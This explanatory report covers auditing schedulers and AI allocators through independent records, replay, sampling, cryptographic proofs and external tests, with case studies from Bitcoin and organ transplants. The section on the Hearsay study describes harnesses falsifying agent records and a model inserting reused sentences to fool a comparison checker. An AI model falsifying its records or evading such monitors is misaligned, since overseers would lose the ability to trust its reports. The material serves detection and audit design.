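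The auditor needs to be sure that there was no override. When a violation consists of something missing, Zhao requires the record that should contain it to be complete for the period. If the cluster team lost an hour of its override log while moving to new disks, the auditor could not reach a verdict on B's start, and the lost hour would be a separate finding about record-keeping. The forecast also needs care because only the allocator writes it, but the auditor can recompute it from the gateway's time limits and the meters' start times.

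Supporting the claim takes much more evidence, and Zhao proves why with a result called the same-records lemma. Suppose March could have gone two ways. In the first, every job in the allocator's log started in the right order, and no other jobs existed. In the second, the same things happened, but job E also arrived before B, and the allocator dropped it. The claim is true only in the first case, but the allocator's log is identical in both, so an auditor who reads only that log must reach the same verdict in both. That verdict must be "undecidable", because "supported" would be wrong in the second case and "contradicted" would be wrong in the first.

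Signing the log doesn't help, because E's absence changes neither the signatures nor the checkpoint. To move from "undecidable" to "supported", the auditor needs a record that the cluster team doesn't write and that would have included E.

The proof assumes that the audited party may leave out actions but never invents them, and that independent writers accurately record what passes through them. The first assumption may not hold here, because an operator could enter a false arrival time for a favoured job in the allocator's log. The auditor should therefore also check that each arrival in the log appears at the gateway with the same time. Zhao illustrates the method with made-up emails from an AI agent and hasn't tested it on real ones.

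### What happened when researchers falsified the records

*Hearsay* (Dai, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested how well people, models and software can check the records of coding agents. The code that runs such an agent, called the *harness*, passes messages between the model and its tools, and usually also writes the record of the run. The researchers examined 16 open-source agent frameworks, including OpenAI's Codex and Google's Gemini CLI, and found none that kept a record an outsider could check without trusting the harness. Three had an append-only log, but the harness wrote it. Language models from two companies read the source code for this audit. They agreed on 15 of the 16 verdicts and differed on the last only over partial credit. People checked a sample of the wider audit, but not these verdicts.

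The researchers then added a hash chain to one harness and made the harness write false records. In 14 runs it left out a reply from the model, and in another 14 it added a sentence that the model had never produced. The hash chain verified on all 28 runs. The harness falsified each record while writing it, so there was no later change to detect.

SWE-agent, a widely used harness, lost content without any interference from the researchers. When the model requested several tool calls at once, the harness rejected the reply, prompted the model for a single call, and recorded neither the reply nor the rejection. This or a similar rejection affected 19 of 28 runs with one model. Overall, 33 of 365 unaltered records had gaps that would have misled a reader, and nearly all 33 came from SWE-agent.

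Careful reading didn't reliably reveal altered records. Dai and colleagues made one change to each of 115 records and mixed the altered versions with the originals. The best reader, Claude Sonnet 5, noticed 49% of the alterations and wrongly flagged 5% of the originals. Gemini 3.1 Pro noticed 85% but also flagged 42% of the originals, so its warnings were of little use. Panels of three people noticed 37% and flagged 10% of the originals. The researchers deliberately made the changes hard to spot, so readers might do better with cruder changes.

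A second record worked much better. The researchers kept a ledger outside the harness, at the two points the harness couldn't avoid: its traffic with the model, and the processes and files it touched on the computer. A program compared the two records in both directions. Anything only in the ledger was an omission, and anything only in the harness's record was an invention or a change. With the rules fixed before the runs took place, this comparison caught 64 of 66 alterations and wrongly flagged none of 84 clean records. (It did report missing tool calls in 15 of the 84, but those were SWE-agent's own gaps.)

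The result was less clear in an earlier round, where the comparison caught 109 of 115 alterations but also flagged 37 of 115 clean records under the exemptions named in advance. The number of clean records flagged fell to one after the researchers read those records and added exemptions. The later test is stronger evidence because its rules were fixed beforehand.

The researchers also attacked their own method. They gave a model the comparison rules and asked it to insert false statements that the program would accept. All 65 attempts with new text failed, but all 35 that reused a genuine sentence from elsewhere in the record succeeded. A one-line fix stopped this in the next round, although the stricter version also flagged two of 21 clean records from one harness. In another test, a harness changed "test failed" to "test passed" before the model saw it, so the false result entered both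 the record and the ledger's copy of the model traffic. The other half of the ledger, which had recorded how the test process ended, exposed all 11 cases.

All of this concerned coding agents on tasks of at most seven minutes, and none of them allocated anything scarce. Comparing records should be easier for a queue, since job numbers can be matched exactly, whereas Dai and colleagues had to match passages of text. But an allocator can ignore job E without contacting any machine, while a harness has to call the model to get anything done and so leaves traces in somebody else's record. A ledger on the nodes would never show E, so somebody has to record requests as they come in.

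### Second writers for a queue

A *second writer* is a party outside the audited system's control that keeps its own record of the same events. An operator has several candidates, and each would reveal a different omission:

| Second writer | What its record shows | Omission it reveals | What it misses |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Submission gateway | Every request as it arrives | A request that never entered the queue | Favours people ask for by phone |
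| Authorization server | Who received which class, tool permission or administrator's rights | A change of class or a tool permission missing from the allocator's log | What people did with their rights |
| Usage meters on the machines | Which jobs ran, where and when | A job that ran without an allocation decision | Jobs that only waited |
| Receipt held by the requester | That person's own requests | A request that the gateway and the allocator both lost | Everybody else's requests |

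If the gateway counted 1,204 arrivals in March and the allocator's log has 1,203, the auditor can look up the missing one. Suppose it is E. The log is incomplete, but the queue may still have been fair, because E's owner might have withdrawn the job before B started. If the gateway shows no cancellation and B started first with no exception to cover it, E contradicts the claim. A job that appears in the log but not at the gateway came in by another route, or somebody made it up.

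An unrecorded override is the hardest thing to catch with these four records. If an administrator adds 900 points to A and deletes the log entry, the authorization server may show that someone with the right permissions signed in at 11:55, but not what they did. Rerunning the decision without the points would then reveal more than any of the four records.

The receipt is the only one of the four that users keep themselves. *Notarized Agents* (Figuera, 2026) proposes that when an AI agent calls a service, the service should sign a receipt stating what it received, encrypt it so that only the agent's owner can read it, and publish it in a public log. The agent and the company running it can't forge the receipt because they don't have the service's key. This fits tool access directly. If the summarising agent sends its report to an outside address, the mail service's receipt shows the employee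 that the email went out, even if the agent's own log doesn't.

For compute, the roles are reversed because the operator, the party under suspicion, receives the request. Its signature is therefore an admission it can't easily take back, rather than independent evidence. E's owner could show a signed receipt with the arrival time and ask for the matching entry. Beshane (2026), in *The Acknowledgment Point Is the System*, built a working version of this for policy decisions about AI requests. The user keeps the receipt, and the operator must then produce the stored record and proof that it belongs to a sealed batch.

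Figuera points out that a set of receipts doesn't show whether any are missing. Someone who holds three valid receipts can't tell from them whether there should have been a fourth. Someone who submits a job and gets no receipt will at least notice straight away, although they can't prove to anyone else that they submitted it.

### When the witnesses work for the same boss

On a small cluster, one team may run the gateway, the scheduler, the authorization server and the meters. Comparing their four records can still reveal mistakes. Sandia's live queue and accounting database both belonged to Slurm, and comparing them exposed the fault. But the records can't be treated as independent when the concern is a deliberate change, because an administrator who can edit one log can probably edit them all.

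If only some of the writers collude, what they can hide depends on which ones. If the gateway and the allocator agree to drop E, the nodes hold no trace of it, and the receipt is the only evidence. If the allocator colludes with whoever runs the meters, a favored job can run unrecorded. No other user will hold a receipt for that job, so an auditor would need something like the bill from a cloud provider that rents out the machines. Figuera assumes that at least one of the services an agent calls is honest, and accepts that the method can't detect what they all fabricate together.

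The operator can also show different people different histories. It could keep one signed chain that includes E for E's owner and another that omits E for the auditor. Each chain would pass every check by itself. Beshane warns that nobody will detect this unless users compare the latest hashes they have received or an outside witness collects them. A public page where the operator must post one hash an hour would be enough for the comparison, if users look at it.

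The company that supplied Dai and colleagues' model kept its own copy of every call, which the researchers couldn't alter. They retrieved all 708 calls from one set of runs, and each matched their ledger byte for byte. An operator that uses a rented language model as its allocator could ask for the same kind of copies. These would show what the model answered and which prompts it received, including whether E was in them, but not whether the model's stated reasons were the real ones.

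### What it costs

Signing a receipt takes little time, but waiting for a disk to save it takes longer. Beshane measured both on a desktop-class Apple processor with four parallel workers. When the system signed each receipt but left the record in memory for the computer to save later, the median request took 0.14 milliseconds and the machine handled about 27,000 requests a second. When the system waited for storage to confirm each record, the median rose to 16 milliseconds and the rate fell to about 242 requests a second. Extra workers didn't make this slower mode faster, because records had to go into the log one at a time.

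The delay protects the record against crashes. If the power fails just after the faster system has replied, E's owner may hold a receipt for a record that no longer exists. Each receipt therefore shows whether the record was safely stored. If a receipt is marked "not durable" and the record is later missing, its holder knows that the loss could be an accident.

For a research cluster, 242 durable records a second is plenty. A scheduler that saves a snapshot of the queue every minute would wait 16 milliseconds for the disk each time. Saving a durable record for each of 1,000 ranked jobs would take only about four seconds. But an AI company with 10,000 requests a second would need more than 40 such machines to store every record durably before replying. It would probably save records in batches and accept that a crash could lose the last few. Sealing 100,000 stored records into one signed batch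 took 97 milliseconds.

Nian and colleagues report how much delay a whole check adds to tool requests. A program called Aegis stops each of an agent's tool calls, examines it for risks, applies the policy and writes a signed, chained record. This added a median of 8.3 milliseconds over 1,000 calls, and 1% of the calls took longer than 23.1 milliseconds. The figures don't show how much of the delay comes from writing the record, but users would hardly notice even the total, because a language model typically takes between one and 30 seconds to respond.

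Persuading the second writer to take part may be harder. Figuera concedes that outside services currently have no reason to issue receipts. A university can tell its IT department to keep the gateway's log where the cluster team can't edit it, and to store only the fields that the decision rule needs, but a customer of a commercial provider has to get receipts written into the contract.

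## How auditors test the decisions against the policy

Even with a trustworthy record, an auditor still has to determine whether the operator followed its policy, whether the inputs were true, and whether the policy is defensible. It is best to answer these questions in that order. For example, if the scheduler wasn't using the published weights, last month's waiting times are not evidence for or against those weights.

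Kroll, Huey and colleagues (2017), in *Accountable Algorithms*, use the term *procedural regularity* for decisions that follow announced rules, applied consistently in each case. They stress that regular decisions can still come from a bad policy. Such decisions can also rest on false facts, so each question needs its own methods:

| Question | Methods | What the auditor needs |
| --- | --- | --- |
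| Did the operator follow its policy? | Replay, cryptographic proofs, matched pairs, a review of overrides | Decision records, or at least the ability to submit requests |
| Were the inputs true? | Tracing a sample of inputs back to their origin | Usage data, machine logs and people to ask |
| Is the policy defensible? | Comparing groups, replaying the queue under other rules | Months of records and the site's reasons for its rules |

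### Replaying the noon decisions

To replay the ranking of the three jobs, the auditor multiplies the stored factors by the weights in settings version 12:

- A: 0.5 × 1,000 + 0.20 × 10,000 + 0.4 × 1,000 + 1.0 × 1,000 = 3,900
- B: 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.35 × 10,000 + 0.1 × 1,000 + 1.0 × 1,000 = 4,700
- C: 0 × 1,000 + 0.045 × 10,000 + 0.05 × 1,000 + 1.0 × 1,000 = 1,500

This gives the recorded order of B, A, C. The auditor then applies the backfill rule to the noon snapshot and confirms that C fitted into the gap before B was forecast to start.

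The auditor should write this calculation from the text of the policy instead of reusing the site's program. Suppose a bug in the program rounds fair-share factors to one decimal place. B's 0.35 becomes 0.4, and B scores 5,200 points every time anyone runs the program. A separate calculation gives 4,700, which exposes the bug.

If a learned model makes the decisions, the auditor can't write out the rule as a formula and can only rerun the saved parameters. If it is a language model that picks words at random, the auditor has to rerun it many times. Rerunning can confirm which model the operator used, but not whether that model follows the written policy.

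To find out what replay misses, an auditor can plant faults in a copy of the system and its records:

| Planted fault | Record | Replay | Caught? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Someone edits B's score | B has 4,900 | B has 4,700 | Yes |
| The scheduler uses a fair-share weight of 4,000 | A first, 2,700 to 2,600 | B first, 4,700 to 3,900 | Yes |
| The scheduler starts C despite a three-hour limit | C starts at noon | C waits | Yes |
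| The accounting system charges a stranger's job to A | A has 3,900 | A has 3,900 | No |

Replay starts from the recorded fair-share factor of 0.20, so it misses the one fault that makes A lose its place. It would also miss that fault in every later decision that the charge affected.

### Checking a sample of inputs by hand

To catch the wrong charge, the auditor has to trace the 0.20 back to the jobs behind it. The auditor picks a job from the list of charges to A's account and checks who submitted it, which nodes it ran on and how long it ran. A program can do much of the matching, but a person may have to ask a research group whether a job was theirs, or a supervisor whether a thesis is due on Friday.

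A computer can replay every decision, but checks like these take time, so the auditor does them on a random sample. If a share *p* of all cases contain an error, the chance of finding none in a sample of *n* cases is (1 − p)ⁿ. For an error rate of 1% and 300 cases, that is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 4.9%. An auditor who finds no errors in 300 cases can therefore be 95% confident that the rate is below about 1%. A single error among the 300 would raise that limit to about 1.6%.

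Rare errors take far more work to find than common ones. If one case in 1,000 is wrong, the auditor needs to review 2,995 cases for a 95% chance of seeing at least one error. At 20 minutes per case, 300 cases take 100 hours and 2,995 cases take almost 1,000 hours.

The 1% limit also applies only to the cluster as a whole. A department that submits 2% of the jobs would have about six in the sample, and even if all six were clean, its error rate could be as high as 39%. An accounting fault may well affect just one group, so the auditor should draw extra cases from small groups. Overrides are even rarer. If administrators made 12 among 40,000 jobs, a sample of 300 would most likely include none, so the auditor should read all 12.

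The auditor must choose the cases, and only after the operator has sealed the records, because an operator that knew which 300 files the auditor would open could edit them first.

### Checking a policy that stays secret

Replaying a decision requires the policy, which an operator may not want to make public. Kroll and colleagues give the example of tax authorities, whose rules for choosing whom to audit would help tax cheats if published. They add that publishing a rule may not settle doubts, because people can still wonder whether that rule decided their case. Their answer combines two cryptographic tools.

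A *commitment* fixes the operator's policy without revealing it. The operator adds a long random number to the policy text and publishes a hash of the two together. Nobody can read the policy from the hash, and the random number stops people from finding it by testing guesses, such as every plausible fair-share weight. The operator can't later produce a different policy that fits the same hash.

A *zero-knowledge proof* convinces a reader that a statement is true without revealing anything else. In a queue, the two tools would work together like this:

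1. Before March begins, the operator publishes a commitment to its policy.
2. At noon it publishes separate commitments to A's factors and B's factors.
3. It applies the policy and announces that B goes first.
4. It publishes a proof that the committed policy, applied to the committed factors, puts B ahead of A.
5. A's owner runs a public program that checks the proof. The operator also opens the commitment to A's factors for A's owner, who can see that the fair-share factor was 0.20.
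6. If there is a dispute, a court or regulator can order the operator to open the other commitments.

The proof works because a cheat can't predict what the checker will ask. In a simple version, the operator commits to a scrambled copy of the whole calculation, and the checker asks to see one part, chosen at random. Because of the scrambling, one part alone reveals nothing, but a false calculation must contain an inconsistency somewhere. If each round catches a cheat half the time, a cheat has less than one chance in a trillion of passing 40 rounds with fresh scrambling. Newer systems take the random choices from a hash, so the operator can publish a single proof without answering questions from the checker.

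According to Kroll's abstract on Microsoft's *Accountable Algorithms* page, the method can show that a policy operated validly even when the entire policy stays secret. The operator can also prove narrower claims called *invariants*, which are facts about a program that hold whatever its input. *Accountable Algorithms* (2016), a short summary of the article, recommends that policymakers think in these terms. For example, users might care more about the invariant "An owner's job title never changes the score" than about the exact weights.

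Kroll and colleagues apply their tools to the US diversity visa lottery, and a draw for two tool licences could use the same approach. The operator commits to a random seed before anyone applies. After applications close, it combines the seed with a number that nobody involved controls, such as the result of a public lottery. This prevents the operator from picking a seed that favours a friend, and applicants can check the draw.

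When Kroll and colleagues wrote, proving a large computation was far too slow for everyday use. Programmers can now write a rule in ordinary code and have a tool called a zero-knowledge virtual machine generate the proof. Sun, Li and Zhang (2024) reported in *zkLLM* that they could prove a run of a language model with 13 billion parameters in under 15 minutes. An allocator that ranks its queue every minute can't wait that long, but it could commit to each decision immediately and later prove only the ones an auditor picks.

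However, if the operator had committed to a fair-share factor of 0.20, a valid proof about A would still rest on the wrong value. The proof also can't cover a request that the operator left out.

### Testing a queue from outside

Someone with no access to records or proofs can still test the system by submitting jobs. For example, a tester could set up two accounts with equal promised shares and no past usage, one labelled "physics" and the other "history". The tester then submits 200 pairs of identical jobs, one from each account, and notes which job in each pair starts first.

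If the label makes no difference, each account should win about 100 times, with a standard deviation of √(200 × 0.5 × 0.5), or about 7.07. If physics wins 120 times, z = (120 − 100) / 7.07 = 2.83. Chance alone would produce a gap at least this large, in either direction, about five times in 1,000 (p ≈ 0.005).

Small design mistakes can ruin the test. Slurm breaks ties by submission time, so if the tester always submits the physics job a moment earlier, it can start first in all 200 pairs even on a fair machine. The tester should toss a coin to decide the order within each pair. Running jobs also add to an account's usage, so fair-share will start to favour whichever account has run less. The tester can limit this by cancelling both jobs as soon as one starts.

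A test of this size can miss a weaker bias. If physics really goes first 55% of the time, the tester needs about 780 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting it. Even a clear result doesn't show that the site broke its policy, since Slurm lets a site give certain accounts extra points. The tester has to check whether this site has disclosed doing so.

### Queue-jumping on the Bitcoin network

Outsiders can observe Bitcoin's queue without submitting anything. Payments wait in a public pool until a *miner*, one of the parties that compete to extend the shared ledger, includes them in the next batch, called a *block*. Users attach fees to their payments, and by a common norm miners first take the payments with the highest fee per byte.

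Messias and colleagues (2021), in *Selfish & Opaque Transaction Ordering in the Bitcoin Blockchain*, tested whether miners follow the norm of ordering payments by fee rate. They recorded waiting payments with their own computers on the network, so part of their evidence didn't come from the miners. They then sorted the payments in each block by fee rate and compared the result with the miner's order.

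They also tested for favouritism towards particular payments. A group of miners with 10% of the network's computing power should produce about 10% of the blocks that contain any given set of payments. If 100 blocks contained the group's own payments, it would be expected to produce ten of them, with a standard deviation of three. If it produced 25, that would be five standard deviations above the expected number (z = 5), and the group would almost certainly be moving its own payments forward.

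Miners mostly followed the norm, but some large groups sped up their own payments or those of other groups. Some also sold faster treatment for private "dark fees" that other users couldn't see. *On Fairness Concerns in the Blockchain Ecosystem* (2024) returns to these findings and explains why this matters to ordinary users, who choose their fees assuming they can see what everyone else is offering.

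The audit found departures from a norm that no authority had adopted. *On Fairness Concerns in the Blockchain Ecosystem* therefore calls for a debate about what the norms should be, and compares such norms to network neutrality, which stops internet providers from treating traffic differently according to its source or content. It also questions the fee-rate norm, because ranking by fee per byte favours large payments. A $5 fee hardly matters on a $100,000 payment but equals half of a $10 payment.

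### Checking which model answered

Customers of an AI company usually see even less than Bitcoin users, because they receive only text. A company short of computing power could quietly answer some of their requests with a cheaper model. *Are You Getting What You Pay For?* (2025) gives the example of a provider that charges for Llama-3.1-405B but runs the much smaller Llama-3.1-70B, or a compressed copy that stores the model's numbers less precisely. Unlike the switches that Anthropic announces to its users, such a substitution gives the customer no sign that anyone made a decision.

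*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (2025) describes a way to test whether a provider is running the open-weight model it claims to run. Because the weights are available, the auditor can run a genuine copy. In outline, the auditor might use that copy to generate 99 answers to a prompt, add the provider's answer, and rank all 100 by how likely the genuine model was to write them. If the provider runs the same model, its answer is equally likely to have any rank. Over many prompts, too many provider answers near one end of the ranking suggest a different model.

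The test prompts should look like ordinary requests, because a provider that recognised them could send them to the genuine model and everything else to the cheap one.

A provider can also substitute only some of the answers. In October 2026, *API-TAIL* (2026) presented a test for this case. The main difficulty is that honest providers also differ from one another, for example in temperature or in the hidden instructions they add. The test therefore scores how surprising each answer is under the model that the customer paid for:

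> score = (surprise of the answer − typical surprise at temperature T) ÷ standard deviation at temperature T

*API-TAIL* looks for individual answers that stay unusual whatever temperature the auditor assumes. In an invented example, an honest provider uses a higher temperature than the auditor assumes, and all 200 of its answers score around 1 for unusualness. A dishonest provider answers 180 requests with the right model, scoring around 0, and 20 with a substitute, scoring around 3. The dishonest provider's average is only 0.3, so a test based on averages would accuse the honest provider. *API-TAIL* reports that competing tests, when they allowed for the same honest differences, had no power to detect 10% substitution from 200 requests.

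Both methods need the genuine model's probabilities. A customer who pays for a closed model has no copy to compare with, so the provider would have to give an auditor access or supply a proof like those zkLLM produces.

### Patients skipped on the transplant list

Organ transplants in the United States show what can happen when people override a ranking every day and record a reason each time. When somebody donates an organ, software ranks the compatible patients in a *match run*. An organ procurement organisation, the non-profit that recovers and places organs in its region, then offers the organ in that order. If it skips a patient, it enters a code. OPTN's *Allocation Out of Sequence (AOOS)*, a page from the national transplant network that sets the rules, lists five codes that identify such cases:

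- 861: an operational reason at the procurement organisation
- 862: urgency because of the donor's medical condition
- 863: no offer, because the organisation was trying to place the organ faster
- 887: a second code for patients passed over during faster placement
- 799: any other reason, which staff type in

Wilkerson (2025), in *AOOS Workgroup Update*, writes that out-of-sequence organ allocation rose from about 1% in 2019 to about 18% in 2024. GAO's *Systemic Issues Plague Life Saving Organ Transplant Program* gives 19% for 2024. The Honolulu Star-Advertiser (2025), carrying a New York Times investigation, describes one kidney that went to someone 3,557 places below the man whose turn it was.

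Procurement organisations said they skipped patients to save organs that would otherwise go unused. Yu, Husain and colleagues (2026) tested this explanation with naturally matched pairs in *Expedited Transplant Allocation Using a Paired Kidney Cohort*. They found 4,313 donors with one kidney that went to a patient in the proper order and another that went out of sequence. Since both kidneys came from the same donor, the donor's age and medical history can't explain why only one went out of sequence.

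The organisations also started skipping places on the list much earlier. Across all the out-of-sequence kidneys, the first skip typically came at 466th place in 2020 and at 29th in 2024. Yu and colleagues note that a kidney allocated out of sequence before the 100th place doesn't meet the usual definition of hard to place.

Among the pairs, recipients of out-of-sequence kidneys who had been on dialysis had typically spent 2.7 years on it, compared with 4.7 years for the other recipients. They were also more likely to have private insurance (29.1% versus 23.0%). Survival didn't differ significantly. The kidneys in each pair weren't perfectly matched, since 57.7% of the out-of-sequence ones were right kidneys, but Yu and colleagues concluded that neither quality nor timing appeared to explain the choice.

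The codes add little information. Yu and colleagues counted about 15 million entries from 2020 to 2024 for patients whom an organisation had skipped, and 91% carried code 863, which records an attempt to place the organ faster but not why that organ needed faster placement. Only 3,675 entries cited donor medical urgency. More than a million used "other", and the researchers could identify those only by searching the free text for terms such as "expedited", "aggressive" and "open offer".

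A committee decided whether the stated reasons in these cases fitted a permitted purpose and reported to the network's board twice a year (OPTN, 2024). The skipping continued despite this regular review and a complete set of codes. HRSA, the federal agency that oversees the network, wrote in its *Notice of Change in Monthly Routine Allocation Review* that the monthly case reviews "did not lead to meaningful OPTN action" on breaches of policy.

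### What regulators changed

In a February 2025 directive, HRSA (2025) told the network to plan an audit of the "other" codes and to revise its refusal codes, which it had updated only twice in 25 years. HRSA also asked for a definition of an offer, because procurement organisations appeared to be offering organs by phone and text message, where neither the network nor the agency could see them. It rejected the usual defence that an organ would otherwise go to waste, because the rules let a transplant centre redirect such an organ but don't give procurement organisations that power. A procurement organisation could therefore enter an accurate code for an action it had no authority to take.

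In May, HRSA (2025) pointed out that the use of "other" codes had grown from about 10% of match runs in early 2021 to over 30% in early 2022, and asked for a definition that would let analysts count out-of-sequence cases. The network had proposed to review organisations only if they used code 799 above a certain rate. Lynch (2025), in *HRSA Feedback on the OPTN's Proposed AOOS Remediation Plan*, replied that no level of non-compliance was acceptable. But he accepted that there were too many cases to examine one by one, and wanted the committee to look for patterns at each organisation and take up individual complaints.

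A public dashboard followed in August. It showed that 15.2% of June allocations had been out of sequence, according to *HHS expands oversight into organ transplant network* in Becker's Hospital Review. Each procurement organisation also gets a monthly compliance report. HRSA's *Sample OPO Allocation Compliance Report* breaks skips down by code, names the hospitals that receive the most out-of-sequence organs and shows how early in the list the skipping began.

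In December 2025, HRSA learned from one procurement organisation that when a hospital accepted an organ for one patient and then gave it to a backup, the procurement organisation typically changed the first patient's "yes" to a "no" (HRSA, 2025). Raw data also contained answers that were later changed to "bypass". The final data keep only the latest response, so analysts who use them can't see these changes, and published rates may be somewhat wrong.

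By April 2026, early data suggested that out-of-sequence organ allocation had fallen since 2025 (OPTN, 2026). *Good news for the weekend?*, a personal blog, cites a New York Times figure of about 9% in recent months. The fall came after regulators began counting out-of-sequence allocations by organisation and publishing the totals, but they made several changes at once, so nobody can say which of them worked. By April, the network also had a standard definition of an offer that requires electronic documentation, but several other parts of the plan were unfinished or paused.

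If a cluster's administrators must choose an override reason from a menu and they choose "operational" nine times out of ten, the field is always filled in but nobody can tell why they intervened. An auditor should count overrides by administrator, reason and beneficiary, read every entry marked "other", and find out what the site did the last time a reviewer objected to an override.

### When the rule itself is in question

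If following the transplant list wasted organs, the policy would be at fault as well as the people who ignored it. Lynch cites research that found no link between how much an organisation's skipping grew from 2020 to 2023 and how its discards changed. The network's page also reports that non-use went up as skipping rose, but this is weaker evidence because something else may have driven both. *Impact of the 2024 Organ Procurement and Transplantation Network Kidney Donor Profile* lists more higher-risk kidneys and longer transport distances among the possible causes of the skipping, and either could also increase discards.

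The network's working group has developed criteria for deciding in advance which kidneys need to be allocated faster. If the network adopts them, a rule that patients can read will replace some of today's overrides, and the remaining ones will be easier to spot. Similarly, a cluster whose administrators keep adding 900 points for thesis deadlines could include those deadlines in its formula.

An auditor can also replay a month of the queue under different rules, such as a lower fair-share weight. This would show which departments gain, how long large jobs wait and how many nodes stand idle. (It is only an estimate, since users would submit different jobs if the rules changed.)

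These comparisons give the site evidence to discuss, but they don't determine what is fair. Kim (2017) argues in *Auditing Algorithms for Discrimination*, a reply to Kroll and colleagues, that technical tools alone can't prevent discriminatory outcomes, because the causes of bias often lie in society and not in the code. Suppose two research groups have used the same amount of computing, but reviewers promised one of them half the share they promised the other. That group's fair-share factor is lower, so its jobs wait longer. An auditor who replays the decisions finds no error, and every input is accurate. If the reviewers undervalued that group's field, the formula applies their judgement to every job the group submits, even though the field isn't an input.

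The auditor can report the difference in waiting times and ask the reviewers to explain the awards. The site then has to defend how it uses those awards in the queue, or change it.

### Who audits, and what they may see

In the organ case, the committee that reviewed the codes belonged to the same network as the organisations that had entered them. The federal agency now produces the compliance reports itself. A cluster team can find bugs in its own scheduler, but it shouldn't make the final decision on a complaint about its own manager. A university could have its internal audit office decide such complaints and report its findings to the governing body instead of the head of computing. A commercial provider would need an outside firm, and customers should know who pays the firm, who can dismiss it and whether it may publish a finding the provider dislikes.

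Even an independent auditor can do little without access. To replay decisions, the auditor needs more than the published policy and a summary of last month's decisions. The auditor needs the raw records, including values that somebody later changed, and every version of the settings. Tracing inputs also requires the gateway's records, the usage meters, the key that links codes to names, and permission to question staff. Tests with matched pairs work best if the operator agrees to them in general but doesn't know which accounts or dates the auditor will use.

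An auditor with this much access sees private information and has to keep it confidential. The public gets the dashboard rather than HRSA's reports on individual procurement organisations, because the numbers in those reports are often so small that someone could connect a figure to a particular donor or patient.

An operator may still refuse to hand over some records. If it withholds the settings history for March, for example, the auditor can't tell whether the weights used that month were the published ones, and must record the verdict on that question as "undecidable".
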